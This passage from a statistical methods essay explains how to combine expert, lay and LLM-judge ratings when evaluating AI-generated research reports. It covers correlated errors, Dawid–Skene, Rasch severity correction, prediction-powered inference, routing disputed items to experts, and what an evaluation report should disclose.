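If raters had nothing in common except a weak sense of quality, their scores would correlate at *r*², or 0.09 when *r* is 0.3, and the combined score of enough raters would be nearly perfect. Any correlation above *r*² comes from something else that influences them all, such as length or a confident tone. When *r* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.5, almost all of the agreement comes from these influences. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would choose these raters, because they agree with each other more than any others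 in the table. But the combined score of a thousand of them would be less valid than the score of a single rater with an *r* of 0.3.

Adding weak lay ratings to an expert's can make the combined grade less accurate than the expert's alone. Suppose an expert's grades correlate with quality at 0.6, while five lay raters' grades each correlate with quality at 0.1 and with one another at 0.5. The evaluator puts the expert's grades and the lay average on the same scale and weights them equally. If the expert's errors are unrelated to the lay raters', the combined grade correlates with quality at only about 0.5.

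Lay raters can be good enough when the task needs only knowledge they already have. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks: recognising emotion, rating how similar two words are, deciding whether one statement follows from another, putting events in order and choosing the right sense of a word. The paper reports high agreement between the workers' labels and existing expert labels on all five. The comparison was with experts rather than an independent check, but fluent speakers are a good authority on what ordinary words mean. The result gives no reason to expect that lay raters could judge whether a paper on gut bacteria controlled for diet.

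*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a newer study, shows a pattern that suggests averaging will help. German-speaking crowdworkers labelled hate speech from TikTok, and an expert relabelled 120 of the items. The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, but the workers' kappa with each other was only 0.47. Many of the workers' mistakes were therefore probably unrelated, and a majority vote could remove some of them. The expert's kappa with the majority was 0.73. The imaginary lay raters who accepted every claim with a citation showed the opposite pattern, agreeing with each other far more than with the truth.

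### Estimating each rater's mistakes

A majority vote counts every rater equally, even if some are much more accurate than others. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdworkers to evaluate automatic explanations of AI models' inner workings. Using Bayes' rule to combine their yes-or-no ratings gave better results than taking the average or the majority.

The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, also uses Bayes' rule and estimates each rater's error rates without an answer key. For claims that raters mark as true or false, a common way to fit it is as follows:

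1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each claim.
2. Count how often each rater departs from the provisional answers, separately for true and false claims.
3. Use these error rates to calculate a new probability that each claim is false, which gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose half of all claims are false. One rater marks 90% of the claims correctly, and two others each mark 60% correctly, whether the claims are true or false. If the accurate rater marks a claim as false and the other two mark it as true, the odds that it is false are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, so the probability that the majority is wrong is 80%.

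The model assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Shared errors break this assumption and can lead the model to give the wrong raters too much weight. In the earlier example of 100 claims, 60 are true, 29 are false but have a citation, and 11 are false with no citation. Five lay raters accept every claim with a citation, and one expert marks every claim correctly. The majority vote accepts the 29 false claims with citations. Measured against that vote, the expert appears to wrongly reject 29 of 89 true claims, while the lay raters look almost perfect. Repeating the steps doesn't correct this, because the model now gives the expert's rejections little weight.

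An evaluator can reduce the problem by including claims with known answers, such as planted errors, and measuring raters' error rates on them. The evaluator would then find that each lay rater accepts 75% of false claims. But if only the lay raters grade a new claim and all five accept it, the model still counts their marks as five separate pieces of evidence. It would give an 86% probability that the claim is true, but only 67% of such claims are true.

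Errors also cluster on difficult items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) asked 13 language models and three PhD students to classify texts for 14 political science tasks. In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. A single error rate for each rater does not capture this difference. Nakamura and colleagues also argue that some texts have no single correct label, whereas the Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one.

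### Correcting for severity

The Dawid–Skene model is for categories such as true and false. For scores on a scale, evaluators can use a *many-facet Rasch model*, which separates the quality of the work from the severity of the rater. It models the odds that a report gets a score of *k* rather than *k* − 1:

$$\ln \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = Q - D - S - T_k$$

Here *Q* is the quality of the system, *D* the difficulty of the question, *S* the severity of the rater, and *T<sub>k</sub>* the extra difficulty of reaching score *k*. In the opening example, the model would attribute the two-point gap between experts and lay raters to severity and rank A higher, despite the unbalanced mix of raters.

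Combining expert and non-expert ratings works only if enough raters grade both of the systems being compared. If experts graded only system A and lay raters graded only system B, nobody could tell whether A's scores were low because of its quality or because of its raters.

The model also assumes that a severe rater is equally severe towards every system. CLINB's Experts were especially hard on GPT-5, perhaps because of familiarity bias, and a single severity value cannot represent that. The model also cannot separate severity from a difference in what people grade. Fitted to the grades of the sleep report, it would treat the user's 9 and the deep expert's 3 as lenient and strict grades for the same quality, although the user graded clarity and the expert graded accuracy. An evaluator can check for these problems by estimating severity separately for each system. If experts are two points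 stricter than lay raters on one system and four points stricter on another, a single correction would hide a real disagreement.

### Different standards in an astronomy pilot

Written instructions don't always give raters a common standard. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested AI-generated astronomy questions against later research. In the main version, systems proposed questions using papers published through 2020. Raters then read abstracts of later papers and decided whether researchers had answered each question, partly addressed it, asked it independently without resolving it, or not addressed it.

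Two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, labelled the same 90 items without knowing which system had written each question. Their kappa was only 0.17. The non-expert labelled 9 items "not addressed" and the team labelled 24 that way, so later research had engaged with 90% of the questions according to the non-expert and 73% according to the team.

Mao suggests that the raters differed in how sceptical they were about whether a question had been substantially resolved. Correcting for severity would probably remove only part of their disagreement. They gave different labels to more than half of the 90 items, but their different use of "not addressed" requires disagreement on only 15. Some of the rest may come from different standards for the other labels. The comparison also involves only one non-expert, who was the first author of one of the submissions under test.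 Blinding reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't make this person a typical non-expert.

Five LLM judges agreed with the professional team as well as the non-expert did, or slightly better, with kappas from 0.17 to 0.26. The two newest models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so an evaluator who checked only whether LLM judges agreed with each other would have greatly overestimated how well they matched people. Mao concludes that the labels themselves need redesigning. He recommends using fewer categories, giving them conditions raters can check, and testing whether people agree on the labels before using them to validate an LLM judge.

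Items with known answers can help measure how strict a rater is. Mao paired each question with papers retrieved for a different question, so the papers should have been irrelevant. The main LLM judge, GPT-4.1, still labelled 20% of the questions as engaged, compared with 74% with the right papers. Giving the same mismatched items to the human raters would have shown whether the non-expert was too lenient or the team too strict.

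Comparisons between systems varied less from judge to judge than the rates themselves. Three LLM judges often assigned different labels but agreed on the main comparison. To produce one set of questions, a program found pairs of papers with conflicting findings, and a language model turned each conflict into a question. All three judges found that later research answered more of these questions than of the ones the model wrote without the program. Mao therefore recommends comparing systems only under the same judge and always naming the rater when quoting a rate.

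### Correcting lay ratings with a sample of expert ratings

An evaluator who wants to know how experts would grade a large set of reports may be able to use lay ratings even if they are badly biased. Suppose lay raters grade 1,100 reports and experts also grade a random 100 of them. The evaluator takes the lay average for the other 1,000 and adds the average difference between expert and lay grades on the 100:

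$$\text{estimate} = \bar{L}_{1000} + (\bar{E}_{100} - \bar{L}_{100})$$

If lay raters give 1,000 reports an average of 7.4, and on the 100 that experts also graded the lay average is 7.3 and the expert average is 5.1, then the lay ratings are 2.2 points too high on those 100. Subtracting that difference gives an estimated expert average of 7.4 − 2.2 = 5.2 for all 1,000. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) developed it for machine-learning predictions, but lay ratings can take their place.

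The correction removes the lay raters' average bias however large it is, but it adds noise if lay and expert grades are only weakly related. With standard deviations of 1.5 for lay grades and 1.6 for expert grades, and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{1000} + \frac{1.6^2 + 1.5^2 - 2\rho \times 1.6 \times 1.5}{100}}$$

At a correlation of 0.7, this is 0.13, which is better than the 0.16 from the 100 expert grades alone. At a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.19, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the lay ratings.

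Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the cheap ratings an adjustable weight, *w*:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{E}_{100} + w\,(\bar{L}_{1000} - \bar{L}_{100})$$

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves only the expert grades. The best weight depends mainly on how closely the two sets of grades are related.

| Correlation between lay and expert grades | Best weight | Standard error, experts alone | Standard error, weight of 1 | Standard error, best weight |
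|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

With the best weight, the 1,000 extra lay ratings are worth about 80 more expert ratings at a correlation of 0.7, but only about 9 at 0.3. Collecting more lay ratings would help little, because even at a correlation of 0.7, an unlimited number would not quite double the value of the 100 expert ratings.

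In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the 100 reports that both groups graded. Angelopoulos and colleagues say their method always improves on using the expert grades alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee holds only for very large samples. If grades follow a bell curve, estimating the weight improves the result only when the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert grades. The threshold is about 0.10 for 100 expert grades and 0.24 for 20. Estimating the weight from the same grades that go into the average can also make the confidence interval too narrow. To avoid this, the evaluator can split the expert grades in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two results. However, this raises the threshold for 100 grades to about 0.14.

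Gao and colleagues show that when evaluators compare two systems on the same questions, the share of expert grades saved depends on how well non-expert and expert ratings agree about the difference between the systems on each question. Lay raters might recognise which questions lead to poor reports but be unable to tell the two systems apart. Their grades would then correlate well with the experts' but save almost no expert grading. With a very large number of non-expert ratings, the share of expert grades saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the differences, so a correlation of 0.7 saves about half and 0.3 saves 9%.

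A simpler way to use lay or automatic scores is to sort reports into groups by score, have experts grade the same share of each group at random, and average the experts' grades. Each group then counts in proportion to its size, so the average needs no statistical correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this method on three sets of human preferences and on answers from 19 question-answering systems. When they sorted items into ten groups, adding the best fixed correction of the kind they tested reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. An evaluator without a statistician could reasonably use the simpler method without a correction.

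All these methods estimate the grade that the experts would have given. They don't correct errors that experts share, and they require the experts to grade a random sample. If experts choose the reports they feel most confident about, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did, the difference between their grades and the lay raters' may not be the same on the other reports.

### Sending disputed items to experts

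Experts could also concentrate on the items that cheaper raters disagree about. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether experts also disagree about the texts that divide language models. For each of two tasks, they chose the 10 texts on which 13 models agreed most and the 10 on which the models agreed least. Five specialists, two for one task and three for the other, classified the texts. The specialists agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least.

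The test was small. It used only the extreme cases, so the difference would probably be smaller for typical texts. It also measured agreement, and experts can agree on a wrong label. But the drop is large, and running several language models costs much less than asking several experts.

Disagreement among crowdworkers was less useful in this test. They agreed with each other more often on the texts where the models split (66%) than on the texts where the models agreed (60%). Across all 14 tasks, though, crowdworkers disagreed more about the texts where the models split.

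A single expert can't settle many of these disputes. With only two possible labels, 60% agreement is not far above the 50% expected by chance, so a second expert would often disagree with the first. The evaluator can ask several experts and report how they split, or clarify the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer rules for one task, agreement among the three PhD students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64.

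Experts also need to check some of the items on which the cheaper raters agree, because those raters can all make the same mistake. Suppose LLM judges unanimously accept 800 of 1,000 claims and split over the other 200. If 10% of the accepted claims and 40% of the disputed ones are false, each group contains 80 false claims. Experts who check only the disputed claims will miss the 80 that every judge accepted.

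The evaluator then has to weight the results. If experts check 50 accepted claims and 150 disputed ones, they will find about 5 false claims in the first group and 60 in the second. Pooling them suggests that 32.5% of all claims are false. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 claims gives the right answer:

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 16\%$$

Liu and colleagues found that, even with correct weights, putting most of the experts' effort into uncertain items sometimes reduced error and sometimes increased it, because people's judgements can vary widely on items that seem certain from their automatic scores. Changing the plan halfway through can also make confidence intervals less reliable. When Liu and colleagues used early human labels on the question-answering data to decide where to collect more, and then pooled all the labels, their 95% confidence intervals contained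 the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Routing can also bring back the reversal from the opening example. If A's reports cause more disagreement than B's, more of them go to the experts, who grade more strictly. Pooling the grades then penalises A because raters disagreed about its reports. Both systems get the same share of expert grades if experts grade both systems' reports on a question whenever the cheaper raters disagree about either one.

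### What to disclose about raters

A reader can't detect most of these problems from a final score. A report on an evaluation should therefore disclose:

- *What the raters knew about the items they graded.* "PhD-level experts" could mean deep experts on one question and near-experts on the next. The report should say how the evaluator matched raters to items.
- *How many raters and items there were, and who graded what.* The number of ratings alone can hide the fact that two people supplied most of them. A table of ratings by system and rater type would expose an unbalanced mix.
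- *The working conditions.* These include pay, training, time per item, access to sources, and whether raters actually opened those sources.
- *The exact question and instructions.* Nakamura and colleagues recommend publishing the full coding rules. Readers also need to know how the evaluator counted ties.
- *What the raters could see and what they stood to gain.* This covers whether they knew which system wrote each output, and whether they had built a system, written the rubric or worked on a cited paper.
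- *Results and agreement for each rater type.* The report should give agreement within each type and between types, along with how often each type used each score, since the same percentage agreement can come from very different standards.
- *How the evaluator combined the ratings.* This means the weights, the rule for choosing which items experts graded, any statistical correction, and the number of ratings the evaluator excluded and why.
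- *Any independent check.* If there was none, the report should say that its scores measure opinion.

A short disclosure for the opening example could read: "Four microbiologists who study gut bacteria and 60 lay raters graded both systems' reports on the same 100 questions, without knowing which system wrote each one. The experts graded accuracy and gave A 6.0 and B 5.0. The lay raters graded clarity and gave A 8.0 and B 7.0. We did not combine the two scores. No rater had worked on either system, and the experts opened at least three cited papers per report."
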